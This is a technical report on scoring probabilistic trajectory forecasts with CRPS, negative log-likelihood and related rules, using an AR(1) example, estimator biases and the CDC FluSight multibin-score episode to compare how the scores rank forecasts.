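# Scoring Long-Horizon Probabilistic Forecasts with CRPS, Negative Log-Likelihood and Dynamic Time Warping

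## What a probabilistic trajectory forecast is and what scoring it means

A probabilistic trajectory forecast is a probability distribution over the whole future course of a quantity, such as the temperature in a city for every hour of the coming week or the gap between two cars for every tenth of a second over the next minute. A trajectory, or path, is the sequence of values the quantity takes over successive time steps, and the horizon is the number of steps ahead the forecast reaches. Some forecasts are given as formulas, but many come from a stochastic simulator, a program that uses random draws and so produces a different path on every run, even with the same settings and starting conditions. Each run gives one sample path, or rollout. The set of sample paths drawn for one forecast is an ensemble, which approximates the simulator's distribution because, for most simulators, that distribution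 can't be written down.

*A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) concerns simulators of how one driver follows another. It treats the whole distribution of paths as the prediction, including the average path, variation, extremes and dependence through time. An observed drive is one draw from an unknown distribution. Scoring the forecast means assigning a number to the pair formed by the forecast distribution and the single observed path.

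### A running example

It helps to have a case in which the true distribution is known. Take the process

Y(t) = 0.9 Y(t−1) + e(t),

where the noise terms e(t) are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 0.19. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Each value keeps nine tenths of the one before it and adds a fresh disturbance. If Y(t−1) has variance v, then Y(t) has variance 0.81v + 0.19, and v = 1 is the only value that reproduces itself, so the long-run variance is 1. Neighbouring steps correlate at 0.9 and steps h apart at 0.9 to the power h, which is 0.59 at five steps and 0.35 at ten. (The course notes *Autoregressive Models* give the general formulas.) The example is less artificial than it looks. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, use the same recursion to simulate the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck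 process, a standard model in physics and chemistry of a quantity that fluctuates around a resting value. The recursion is exact for any step size.

If the forecaster does not know the starting value, the correct forecast for every step is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1). A forecaster who had seen Y(0) = 2 could do better at the early steps. The correct forecast would then have mean 1.8 and variance 0.19 at step 1, and mean 0.70 and variance 0.88 at step 10. By step 50 the starting value has practically no influence. From here on, the starting value is unknown by default, because this keeps the distribution at each step as simple as possible and leaves all the interesting structure in the dependence between steps.

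### Why a point-by-point comparison fails

If we run the simulator many times and average the squared difference between each run and the observed path at each step, a broken simulator can score better than a perfect one. In the running example, a perfect simulator and reality draw independently from N(0,1) at every step, so the expected squared difference is 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A broken simulator that returns zero at every step has an expected squared difference of 1, so it scores better, and collecting more data makes that ranking more certain.

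Zhou and colleagues prove in general that the expected run-by-run squared error is the squared distance between the simulator's mean path and the true mean path, plus the total variance of the simulator, plus the total variance of reality. The simulator's spread counts as error even when it is right, so tuning a simulator to minimise this error pushes its randomness towards zero whenever the spread can change without moving the mean. Comparing the observed path with the ensemble average removes the simulator's variance from the score, so a simulator with far too much spread scores the same as a correct one. Scoring only the run closest to the observation is no better, because the spread that scores best changes with the number of runs. Researchers had used all three objectives to calibrate car-following models.

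The charts that usually accompany forecasts can mislead in a similar way. Their smooth central line joins the means or medians of the separate steps. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that this line is not a draw from the forecast, because averaging removes the fast fluctuations that every real path has. A forecaster who knows that Y(0) = 2 would draw a curve falling smoothly to zero, but the process will essentially never follow that curve.

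### Marginal and joint distributions

The marginal distribution is the forecast for a single time step. The joint distribution covers all the time steps, including how they depend on one another. In the running example, every marginal is N(0,1), and the joint distribution also contains the correlations of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on.

Suppose another forecaster issues N(0,1) for every step but draws each step independently. Its marginals are exactly right, but its paths are too jagged. The change from one step to the next has a standard deviation of about 1.41, compared with about 0.45 for the true process. This happens in practice with time-series foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many series so that they can forecast new ones. Some of them output a separate distribution for each future step, all at once. Sampling from each distribution separately takes little compute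 but gives unrealistic paths, as *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) illustrates. Generating the path one step at a time restores the correlations, but N sample paths over a horizon of H steps then take on the order of N × H passes through the network.

The marginal is enough to find the chance that Y exceeds 2 at step 7, but not the chance that two neighbouring values add up to more than 3. The sum has variance 3.8 under the true process and 2 under the independent rival, so the probabilities are about 6.2% and 1.7%. The same problem arises in Perez-Diaz and colleagues' example of a risk manager who asks for the probability of a cumulative loss of more than 5% over five days. They prove that marginals cannot determine the probability of such path-dependent events, because infinitely many joint distributions share the same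 marginals but give different probabilities. An ensemble of whole paths converts to marginals without any further assumption, since one ignores the other steps. Building a joint distribution from marginals requires an assumption about dependence, for instance through a copula, a function that ties separate marginals together. Perez-Diaz and colleagues also surveyed recent foundation models and found that two thirds produce only point forecasts or step-by-step parametric ones.

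Checks that look at one time step at a time also miss errors in how a forecast's values are correlated over time. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated ten-step paths from an AR(1) process with N(0,1) marginals and compared them with 50-member ensembles whose correlations decayed too fast or too slowly. By construction, no test of calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) at a single fixed time could detect these errors.

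### Real history or the model's own output

Many forecasting models build a path by predicting each value from the ones before it, and there are two ways to evaluate them. In teacher-forced evaluation, the model receives the real history before every prediction, so it only ever predicts one step ahead. In free-running evaluation, the model receives its own earlier predictions as input, so errors in them can affect later predictions.

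The terms "teacher-forced" and "free-running" come from training neural networks. *Professor Forcing* (2016) contrasts a network whose inputs are clamped to a training sequence with one that generates its own inputs. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) explains that a model trained only in the first mode never sees the noisy inputs it will produce for itself in use, a problem known as exposure bias. The choice of mode is separate from the choice of score. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) treat the two as independent, with either a Gaussian log-likelihood or CRPS as the score and either teacher-forced or free-running evaluation.

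A model can do well under teacher forcing and badly when it runs freely. Suppose a forecaster wrongly models the running example as a random walk, Y(t) = Y(t−1) + noise, with noise variance 0.2. Under teacher forcing, its one-step errors have variance 0.2, against 0.19 for the correct model. After 50 free-running steps, however, its forecast variance is 10, while the true variance is 1. The random walk has no pull back towards zero, which hardly affects one-step errors but lets the forecast variance keep growing.

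Point predictors err in the opposite direction, producing paths that fluctuate too little. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average next value, which in the running example is 0.9 times the current one. Under teacher forcing, no other point prediction has a smaller squared error. But when the network's outputs are fed back in, the path shrinks by a tenth at each step until it is flat at zero. Huang and colleagues derived this decay and observed it in a convolutional network and a Transformer run freely over windows of 1,024 steps. They measured the Transformer's error on the logarithm of the power spectrum, which shows how strongly a series fluctuates at each frequency. The mean squared error was 6.06 for a process with a correlation time of one step and 0.009 for one with a correlation time of a thousand steps, where the forecast had only partly decayed by the end of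 the window.

This failure comes from predicting points. A sequential model that outputs a distribution and samples from it at each step does not collapse, and it can be exact for this process. It can still drift into histories unlike any in its training data, and in the worst case its error grows with the square of the horizon. Huang and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

### Scoring rules and propriety

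A scoring rule is a function S(P, y) that assigns a penalty to a forecast distribution P once the outcome y, which may be one number or a whole path, is known. In this report, lower scores are better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards instead, so its inequalities are reversed.

If outcomes really come from a distribution Q, the forecast P has the expected score

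S(P, Q) = E[S(P, Y)], with Y drawn from Q.

This is the average penalty that P would collect if the same situation came up again and again. A scoring rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that no forecast has a smaller expected penalty than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if the true distribution is the only winner:

S(Q, Q) < S(P, Q) whenever P differs from Q.

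A scoring rule is proper or strictly proper relative to a class of distributions, such as those with a density or those with a finite mean. Strictness matters because a rule that gives every forecast a penalty of zero is proper but useless. Averaged over individual runs, the squared error above is improper, because the flat line at zero gets a lower penalty than the truth (1 against 2). The squared error of the forecast's mean is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast with the right mean ties with the true one.

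The idea began as a way to keep forecasters honest. A forecaster who believes Q and wants the smallest expected penalty should report Q, and under a strictly proper rule should report nothing else. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. His score applies to events that either happen (y = 1) or do not (y = 0), and the penalty for a stated probability p is (p − y)². If the true probability is q, the expected penalty works out to

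(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Even the perfect forecast has an expected score of q(1 − q), because the event is uncertain.

Under a proper score, the correct forecast does best on average, but a wrong forecast can score better on a single outcome. In the running example, the chance that Y exceeds 1 at a given step is about 0.16. Suppose one forecaster says 0.16 and another says 0.5. If the event happens, the correct forecaster's penalty is 0.71 and the wrong one's is 0.25. If it does not, the penalties are 0.03 and 0.25. The wrong forecast therefore scores better about one time in six. The chance that it has the better average score falls to about 6% over ten independent occasions and is negligible over a hundred.

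Consecutive steps of a trajectory are usually not independent. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9, a hundred consecutive steps of one path estimate the long-run mean about as precisely as six independent draws would. An evaluation on one long path may therefore rest on much less evidence than its length suggests. The usual practice is to average scores over many forecast situations and prefer the forecaster with the lower average. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this comparison is direct only when both forecasters face the same situations, since some are harder to predict than others.

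Propriety guarantees that, in the long run, no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. It does not determine how to rank two forecasts that are both wrong, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. It also does not guarantee that a simulator can represent the true distribution, or that a finite dataset can distinguish two similar parameter settings.

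### What each measure needs as input

The three measures take different inputs. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), or log score, needs a probability density, which it evaluates at the outcome, whether that is one value or a whole path. An ensemble doesn't provide a density, so the user must first estimate one, for instance by smoothing the samples. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, caution that the result can be fragile when the outcome lands in the tails. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) needs the observed value at one time step and either the cumulative distribution or a set of samples at that step. Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two paths rather than probability distributions, and allows time to stretch or compress locally. To apply it to an ensemble, the user has to pick one sample path, average the ensemble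 into a single path, or compute a distance for each path and combine the results, and this choice is part of the scoring method.

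## How NLL and CRPS score a forecast at one time step

At each time step, the outcome is a number y and the forecast is a marginal distribution. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the value is at most z, and let f(z) be the forecast density, if there is one. NLL and CRPS are both strictly proper, but they can rank two wrong forecasts in opposite orders. The running example, where the true distribution at every step is N(0,1), shows why.

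### The negative log-likelihood

The score is

NLL(F, y) = −log f(y),

with the natural logarithm. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this works out to

0.919 + log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

A wider forecast always increases the log σ term, but it reduces the last term when the outcome lands far from μ.

To show strict propriety, suppose that outcomes have density q and that a forecaster issues density p. The forecaster's expected penalty exceeds that of the true forecast by

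E[−log p(Y)] − E[−log q(Y)] = ∫ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) dy.

The integral on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p lies from q. It can't be negative. For any positive x, log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p/q gives

∫ q log(p/q) ≤ ∫ q (p/q − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0,

and reversing the sign turns the left side into the divergence. Equality requires p = q, so the true density is the only winner. Its own expected penalty is the entropy of the true distribution, which is 1.419 for N(0,1).

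NLL is also local, meaning that it depends only on the forecast's density at the outcome. Suppose y = 0 and one forecast is N(0,1), while another has a constant density of 0.399 between −0.5 and 0.5 and puts the remaining 60% of its probability close to 100. Both have a density of 0.399 at y = 0, so both have an NLL of 0.919, but the first has a CRPS of 0.23 and the second has a CRPS of about 36.

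Supporters of locality argue that a forecast should be judged only on the probability it gave to what happened, since no other part of it has been tested. Critics object that NLL gives no credit for a near miss. If two forecasts give the outcome the same tiny density, they get the same NLL, even if one concentrated its probability close to the outcome and the other far away.

### The continuous ranked probability score

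CRPS compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. At any fixed threshold z, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most z. CRPS therefore adds up Brier scores over all thresholds.

Propriety follows from the Brier result. If G is the true cumulative distribution, the expected Brier score at threshold z is (F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z)), and integrating gives

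E[CRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ (F − G)² dz + ∫ G(1 − G) dz.

The expected CRPS is the integral of (F − G)² plus the integral of G(1 − G), where F is the forecast CDF and G is the true CDF. The first integral is zero only when F = G, and the second is the same for every forecaster. When G is N(0,1), the second integral is 1/√π, or about 0.564, so no forecast can have a lower expected CRPS.

For a forecast with a finite mean, the same score has a form that uses only distances between random draws:

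CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The two forms agree because the distance between two numbers equals the length of the set of thresholds that separate them. Writing I for 1{y ≤ z}, the probability that z separates X from y is F(1 − I) + (1 − F)I, and half the probability that z separates X from X′ is F(1 − F). Subtracting gives F² − 2FI + I, which equals (F − I)² because I is either 0 or 1.

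The distance term, E|X − y|, is the average absolute error of a random draw from the forecast. With this term alone, the best forecast would be a single point at the median. Subtracting the spread term, ½ E|X − X′|, reduces the penalty for forecasts whose draws differ from one another. The penalty still rises with width when a normal forecast is very wide, because the distance term grows as 0.80σ and the spread term as only 0.56σ. A forecast with no spread has a CRPS equal to its absolute error, so evaluators can compare point forecasts and distributions on one scale.

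A third form of CRPS uses quantiles. Let q(τ) be the forecast's quantile at probability level τ. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, is τ(y − q(τ)) if the outcome y lies above q(τ), and (1 − τ)(q(τ) − y) if it lies below. At the 90% level, an outcome one unit above the quantile gives a loss of 0.9, and one unit below gives 0.1. CRPS is twice the integral of this loss over all τ from 0 to 1.

For the same forecast, NLL and CRPS are also best at different outcomes. Jordan and colleagues plot both scores for a skewed forecast, a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1.5. NLL is lowest when the outcome equals the mode, 1.5, and CRPS is lowest when it equals the median, about 2.5. As the outcome approaches zero, where the density is zero, NLL rises steeply while CRPS rises gently.

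### Too narrow or too wide

Suppose the truth is N(0,1) and the forecaster gets the mean right but the standard deviation wrong. For a forecast N(0, σ²), the expected scores are

NLL: 0.919 + log σ + 1/(2σ²)

CRPS: √(2/π) √(1 + σ²) − σ/√π.

| Forecast standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.745 | 48.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 2.226 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.564 | 1.419 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 1.737 |
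| 10 | 2.377 | 3.227 |

Both columns reach their minimum at the correct value, because both scores are proper. Relative to the correct forecast, halving the standard deviation raises NLL by 0.807 and doubling it raises NLL by 0.318, so NLL penalizes overconfidence more. CRPS rises by 0.046 when the standard deviation is halved and by 0.092 when it is doubled, so it penalizes excess width more.

The NLL result comes from the factor 1/(2σ²), which multiplies the squared error. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the log σ term by log 2, or 0.69, but raises the average squared-error term from 0.5 to 2. As σ shrinks towards zero, expected NLL grows without limit, while expected CRPS rises only to 0.798, the mean absolute error of a flat line at zero.

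The CRPS result follows from the integral of (F − G)², which stays the same if the forecast and the truth are swapped. Forecasting a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 is therefore as bad as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2, which is the halving error on a scale twice as large. Doubling the standard deviation thus raises the expected CRPS exactly twice as much as halving it. CRPS is also awkward for judging a simulator's randomness, because a normal forecast with the right mean but a standard deviation more than about 2.83 times the true one scores worse than a deterministic forecast of that mean.

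Both forecasts are wrong, so propriety doesn't determine which ordering is right. NLL suits a user who stakes something on the stated probabilities. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* interprets the exponential of the difference between two forecasters' mean log scores as an estimate of what one would win by betting optimally at prices the other set. CRPS suits a user whose losses grow with the distance between forecast and outcome.

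A single CRPS value also doesn't show what kind of error a forecast has. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, explains in its 2025 CRPS guide for hydrologists that causes of a high value include too much spread, too little spread, systematic bias and an occasional wildly wrong ensemble member. It recommends checking bias and spread separately.

### Outliers

The scores differ most when the outcome falls far out in the tail. Under the forecast N(0,1), an outcome of 5 has an NLL of 13.4 and a CRPS of 4.4. An outcome of 10 has an NLL of 50.9 and a CRPS of 9.4. For a normal forecast, NLL grows with the square of the error, while CRPS grows linearly.

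This matters when some of the data are bad. Suppose that one reading in a hundred comes from a faulty sensor that records 10, and the other ninety-nine follow N(0,1). The average NLL is 1.91 for the forecast N(0,1) and 1.86 for a forecast with twice the correct standard deviation, so NLL ranks the wrong forecast first. The average CRPS values are 0.65 and 0.74, so CRPS still ranks the correct forecast first. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* also describes the log score as less robust because it severely penalizes occasional misses.

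If the readings of 10 are real, the argument favors NLL instead. The chance of a value above 10 is about 3 in 10 million under the wider forecast and below 1 in 10²³ under N(0,1), a difference that matters a great deal to someone who insures against such values. Yet when a 10 arrives, the two forecasts' CRPS values are 8.9 and 9.4, only about 6% apart. CRPS therefore gives a forecaster little incentive to get the far tail right, while NLL gives a strong one. The choice between the two scores depends partly on whether the evaluator believes the extreme observations are real.

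### Units and averaging across series

CRPS has the same units as the forecast quantity, so converting every value from kilometres to metres multiplies it by 1000. The same conversion adds log 1000, or about 6.9, to every forecaster's NLL, so differences in NLL between forecasters stay the same.

The distinction doesn't matter for a single series, but it can change who wins when scores are averaged over several. Suppose one series has a true standard deviation of 1 and another has a true standard deviation of 100. Ann's forecasts have half the correct standard deviation on the small series and are perfect on the large one. Ben's are perfect on the small series and 10% too wide on the large one. Ann wins on CRPS, with an excess of 0.046 to Ben's 0.134, even though Ben's error is much smaller relative to the scale of the series. Ben wins on NLL, with an excess of 0.009 to Ann's 0.807.

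Evaluators usually divide CRPS by a measure of scale, such as the average absolute value of the series or the CRPS of a reference forecast. This removes the units but not the differences in difficulty. *Predict, Refine, Synthesize* (Kollovieh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) reports normalised scores for a range of models on eight datasets. The scores range from 0.007 to 0.033 on exchange rates and from 0.311 to 0.754 on a dataset called KDDCup, so a plain average over the two would depend almost entirely on KDDCup.

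### Estimating the scores from samples

A simulator supplies m sample values at each time step rather than a formula. The plug-in estimate of CRPS treats those values as if they were the whole forecast distribution:

(1/m) Σ |Xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|.

The double sum takes O(m²) operations. Jordan and colleagues use an equivalent formula on the sorted samples, which reduces this to O(m log m).

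The plug-in estimate is too high on average. Its double sum pairs each of the m samples with itself, and these zero distances shrink the expected spread term by a factor of 1 − 1/m. For a perfect forecast, the expected distance term is exactly twice the expected spread term, so the expected estimate is 1 + 1/m times the true expected score. With ten samples it is 0.621 instead of 0.564, which is 10% too high, and with a hundred samples it is 1% too high.

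The bias also changes which simulator scores best, because it is proportional to the spread and so penalizes narrow forecasts less. With ten samples per forecast and a true standard deviation of 1, the plug-in score is lowest, on average, for a simulator whose standard deviation is about 0.83. With two samples, the best value is about 0.38. Tuning a simulator on the plug-in score with a small ensemble therefore pushes it towards too little randomness.

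Replacing 2m² with 2m(m − 1) in the denominator removes the bias whether or not the forecast is correct, but the corrected estimate can be noisy. With two samples, it is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, no matter how far apart they are. The plug-in form is still the right one when the m values are themselves the forecast, such as fixed quantiles the forecaster chose, rather than random draws from a distribution.

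Some evaluators average the quantile loss over a few levels instead of integrating over all of them. When the forecast and the true distribution are both N(0,1), twice the average loss over the nine deciles is 0.617, about 9% above the true CRPS. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* uses a denser set with extra levels in the tails, made up of the median and the ends of eleven central prediction intervals. With that set the result is 0.503, about 11% below CRPS, so scores from different sets of levels are not comparable. A finite set also can't distinguish forecasts that agree at the chosen levels. For example, a score based on deciles doesn't depend on how a forecast distributes its outermost 10% on either side, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

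NLL is harder to compute from samples, because samples have no density. Kernel smoothing estimates one by replacing each sample with a small bump and adding up the bumps, but the result depends on their width, called the bandwidth. Suppose the outcome is 5 and the nearest of 100 samples is 2.5. Counting only that sample, a normal bump with a bandwidth of 0.3 gives an NLL of about 39, and a bandwidth of 0.6 gives about 14. The evaluator's choice of bandwidth therefore changes the score by more than most differences between models. When the simulator draws random parameters and then a value from a known density, Jordan and colleagues recommend averaging those densities over the parameter draws, which avoids smoothing the samples.

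The other common method is binning, which evaluators of driving simulators often use. The score is the negative logarithm of the share of samples in the bin that contains the outcome. If no sample landed there, the score is infinite, so evaluators usually add a small constant to every bin or cap the penalty. A cap makes the score improper. With a maximum penalty of 10, an event with a probability below e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, receives the same penalty whether the forecaster states its true probability or zero. The forecaster can therefore improve its expected score by stating zero and assigning the freed probability to other outcomes.

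### The FluSight influenza forecasts

FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since the 2013/14 season, used a scoring rule that departed further from propriety. Teams assigned probabilities to bins, such as the week the season would start or the percentage of outpatient visits due to influenza-like illness in steps of 0.1 points. To give credit for near misses, the organisers scored each forecast by the logarithm of the combined probability of the correct bin and its two neighbours, as set out in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*. A team that gave weeks 44, 45 and 46 probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 would have a penalty of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if the season started in week 45. For illness percentages, the challenge later counted five bins on each side.

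Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, showed that this score encourages forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes the peak is equally likely to fall in week 3, 4 or 5. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected penalty of 0.270. Reporting that week 4 is certain gives a penalty of zero, because the true week will be either week 4 or next to it.

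In general, this happens because the multibin penalty is the ordinary log penalty of a blurred forecast, minus a constant. Blurring spreads each bin's probability evenly over itself and its neighbours. Since the ordinary log score is proper, the forecaster wants the blurred forecast to match their true belief, and so submits a sharper one. This distortion can change which outcome is forecast as most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster believes week 2 has a 60% probability, but the best submission puts about 91% on week 3 and nothing on week 2.

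Bracher then tried the strategy on 2016/17 forecasts by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, a strong participant. He treated each submitted forecast as the team's belief and computed the submission with the best expected multibin score. On the actual outcomes, the altered forecasts scored better for all seven targets. The average penalty for the one-week-ahead illness percentage fell from 0.30 to 0.19. The altered distributions were spikes separated by gaps, which would be of little use to a health department. Bracher doubted that any team had gamed the score deliberately, but warned that routinely tuning forecasts to it could have the same effect.

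Defenders of the multibin score had argued that it measured practically significant accuracy and was insensitive to later corrections of the surveillance data. Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who had used it to compare FluSight models over several seasons, replied to Bracher by discussing which scores are useful in public health. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S* states that the FluSight Network, a collaboration of several teams, did not alter its forecasts to exploit the score. It also reports that the network had optimised most of its component models for the proper single-bin score and its combined forecasts for the multibin score. It notes that single-bin scoring would give all of them the same goal.

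For the 2019/20 season, the CDC changed its scoring rule to the single-bin log score, still capping the penalty at 10, as *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* credits the change to Bracher's work and the response to it. When the challenge returned in 2021/22 with hospital admissions as its target, the evaluators used the weighted interval score. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* uses this score and also checks how often the prediction intervals contained the outcome. The score is twice the average quantile loss over the median and the ends of a set of prediction intervals, so it approximates CRPS.

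The new measure brought back the problem of scale, since admissions differ greatly between states. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* therefore reports each model's score relative to a baseline that carries the current value forward. To review ten seasons in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) had to use two metrics: the exponential of the log score for seasons with illness forecasts, and the logarithm of the relative interval score for seasons with hospital admission forecasts.

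### Scoring only the extreme events

A proper score can also become improper, with its formula unchanged, if the evaluator chooses which outcomes to score, such as only the days of floods or crashes. Lerch (2016), in *Probabilistic forecasting and comparative model assessment, with focus on extreme events*, calls the result the forecaster's dilemma, in which skilful forecasters look bad if people judge them only on extreme events. He demonstrates the effect in simulations and in forecasts of US inflation and economic growth.

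The running example shows how strongly selecting cases by their outcome can favor a worse forecast. Let the truth be N(0,1), and let an alarmist always forecast N(2,1). Over all outcomes, the expected CRPS is 0.564 for the correct forecast and 1.54 for the alarmist's. On the 2.3% of outcomes above 2, the correct forecast averages about 1.82 and the alarmist's about 0.33. The alarmist scores much better on these cases without knowing anything about when large values will occur. Because the selection uses the outcome, which the forecaster did not know, the scored cases no longer come from the distribution that the forecaster was trying to predict.

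A proper alternative puts the emphasis inside the score and keeps every case. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the integrand by a weight w(z) that is large at the thresholds of interest:

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² w(z) dz.

With a weight of 1 above 2 and 0 below, the expected score in the example is about 0.008 for the correct forecast and 0.12 for the alarmist's, because false alarms on ordinary days now count. The score can be computed from an ensemble by replacing any sample or outcome below 2 with 2, then applying the usual CRPS formula. Allen (2023) cautions in *Weighted scoringRules* that some weighting schemes are improper, and that a weighted score may be worse than the ordinary one at telling two forecast distributions apart overall.

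## How the scores extend to whole trajectories

The most common way to score a whole trajectory is to compute CRPS at every step and average the results. If the forecast has marginals F₁, …, F_H and the observed path is y₁, …, y_H, the score is

(1/H) Σ CRPS(F_h, y_h).

The formula uses only the marginals, so two forecasts with the same marginals get the same score on every possible outcome, even if they differ in how values at different times depend on one another.

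### Shuffling the sample paths

Suppose a simulator has produced m sample paths, and at each step we shuffle the m values among the paths, using a new random order each time. CRPS stays the same at every step because its sample formula uses only those values and the observation. The paths themselves, however, can change a great deal. For example, two paths that run from 1.0 to 1.1 and from −1.0 to −0.9 may become paths that run from 1.0 to −0.9 and from −1.0 to 1.1.

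In the running example, shuffling a large ensemble from the correct forecast reduces the correlation between neighbouring steps from 0.9 to about zero. This produces the independent forecast, with its jagged paths, but the expected mean CRPS stays at 0.564.

Xu (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Time-Series Models on Data with Point Masses*, uses this shuffle as a control for trained forecasting models. Xu warns that some programs estimate the spread term of CRPS from randomly paired samples instead of from all pairs. Shuffling changes the pairs, so the estimate moves by about 0.01 even though the true CRPS stays the same. With the exact formula, the shuffled and original scores were equal to machine precision on every dataset.

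CRPS averaged over the steps of a trajectory is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. CRPS is strictly proper at each step, so the expected average is smallest exactly when every marginal is correct. The true joint distribution meets this condition, but so does any other joint distribution with the same marginals.

The same argument applies to NLL if the evaluator computes it from the marginal at each step and adds up the results. In the running example, that sum averages 1.419 per step for both the correct and the independent forecast. "NLL of a trajectory" can mean this sum or the joint NLL, and the two behave very differently.

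### Joint negative log-likelihood

Joint NLL is −log f(y₁, …, y_H), where f is the forecast's density for the whole path. It's strictly proper for joint distributions, by the same Kullback–Leibler argument as for a single number. For a normal forecast with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, it works out to

½ [H log 2π + log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)],

and the correlations enter through Σ.

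In the running example, a forecaster who knows the previous value can predict the next with variance 0.19, while the independent forecast always has variance 1. The independent forecast therefore has a higher expected NLL by ½ log(1/0.19) = 0.830 nats (the unit of NLL with natural logarithms) for each transition between steps. Over the 99 transitions in a 100-step path, the difference adds up to 82 nats. On a typical path, the correct forecast gives the outcome a density more than 10³⁵ times as high as the independent forecast does, although both have the same mean CRPS.

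A simulator rarely supplies f. Estimating it by smoothing samples is already unreliable for one number, and *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) notes that density approximations get worse as the number of dimensions grows. One alternative is to put the ensemble's mean and covariance into the normal formula above, which gives the Dawid–Sebastiani score. This score is proper for any forecast with finite variances, but it isn't strictly proper outside the normal case because it depends only on means and covariances. It also needs more sample paths than time steps. With 50 paths of 100 steps, the estimated covariance matrix has determinant zero, so the formula is undefined.

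### The chain rule and what it hides

Any joint density factors into one-step densities:

f(y₁, …, y_H) = f(y₁) · f(y₂ | y₁) · … · f(y_H | y₁, …, y_{H−1}).

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

joint NLL = Σ −log f(y_h | y₁, …, y_{h−1}).

Each term of the joint NLL scores a one-step prediction given the values that actually occurred, which is teacher-forced evaluation. This makes the joint NLL exact and quick to compute for a model that predicts one step at a time, with no need for simulation. It also means that the calculation never uses values the model generated.

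Brunzema and colleagues point out that fitting a model by teacher-forced likelihood on segments of H steps still optimises one-step predictions, because the loss is a sum of H one-step losses. If the model's learned features are held fixed and the regularisation is scaled to match, the H-step and one-step objectives have the same best parameters.

This is consistent with strict propriety. The one-step densities determine the joint distribution, so a model with every one-step density exactly right is right at all horizons. But small one-step errors can become large errors at long horizons. On the running example, the earlier random walk with noise variance 0.2 has an expected one-step NLL only ½ log(0.2/0.19) = 0.026 nats higher than the correct model's. When it runs freely from a known start at zero, its variance reaches 20 by step 100, and its expected CRPS is 1.13, against 0.56 for the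 correct forecast.

The table compares three forecasts of the 100 steps that follow Y(0) = 0. The independent forecast is N(0,1) at every step.

| Forecast | Joint NLL above the correct forecast (nats) | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.55 |
| Independent | 81 | 0.55 |
| Random walk | 2.4 | 0.84 |

The random walk scores far better than the independent forecast on joint NLL but far worse on mean CRPS. A user who receives each new observation before making the next prediction should prefer the random walk. For a forecast made today of where the process will be in 100 steps, the independent forecast is preferable unless the user also needs realistic paths.

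Joint NLL still includes the long-horizon error. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that no single step or summary of a path can have a larger expected excess NLL than the whole path. The random walk's forecast for step 100 alone has an excess of about 1.0 nats, less than the total of 2.4. But evaluators usually divide the total by the number of steps, and 0.024 nats per step looks negligible.

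*ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of how neural networks memorise sequences of symbols, gives the corresponding identity for predictions that are either right or wrong. The probability of reproducing a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of getting each symbol right, given that all earlier symbols were right. A model that is 99% accurate at every step reproduces a sequence of 100 symbols about 37% of the time.

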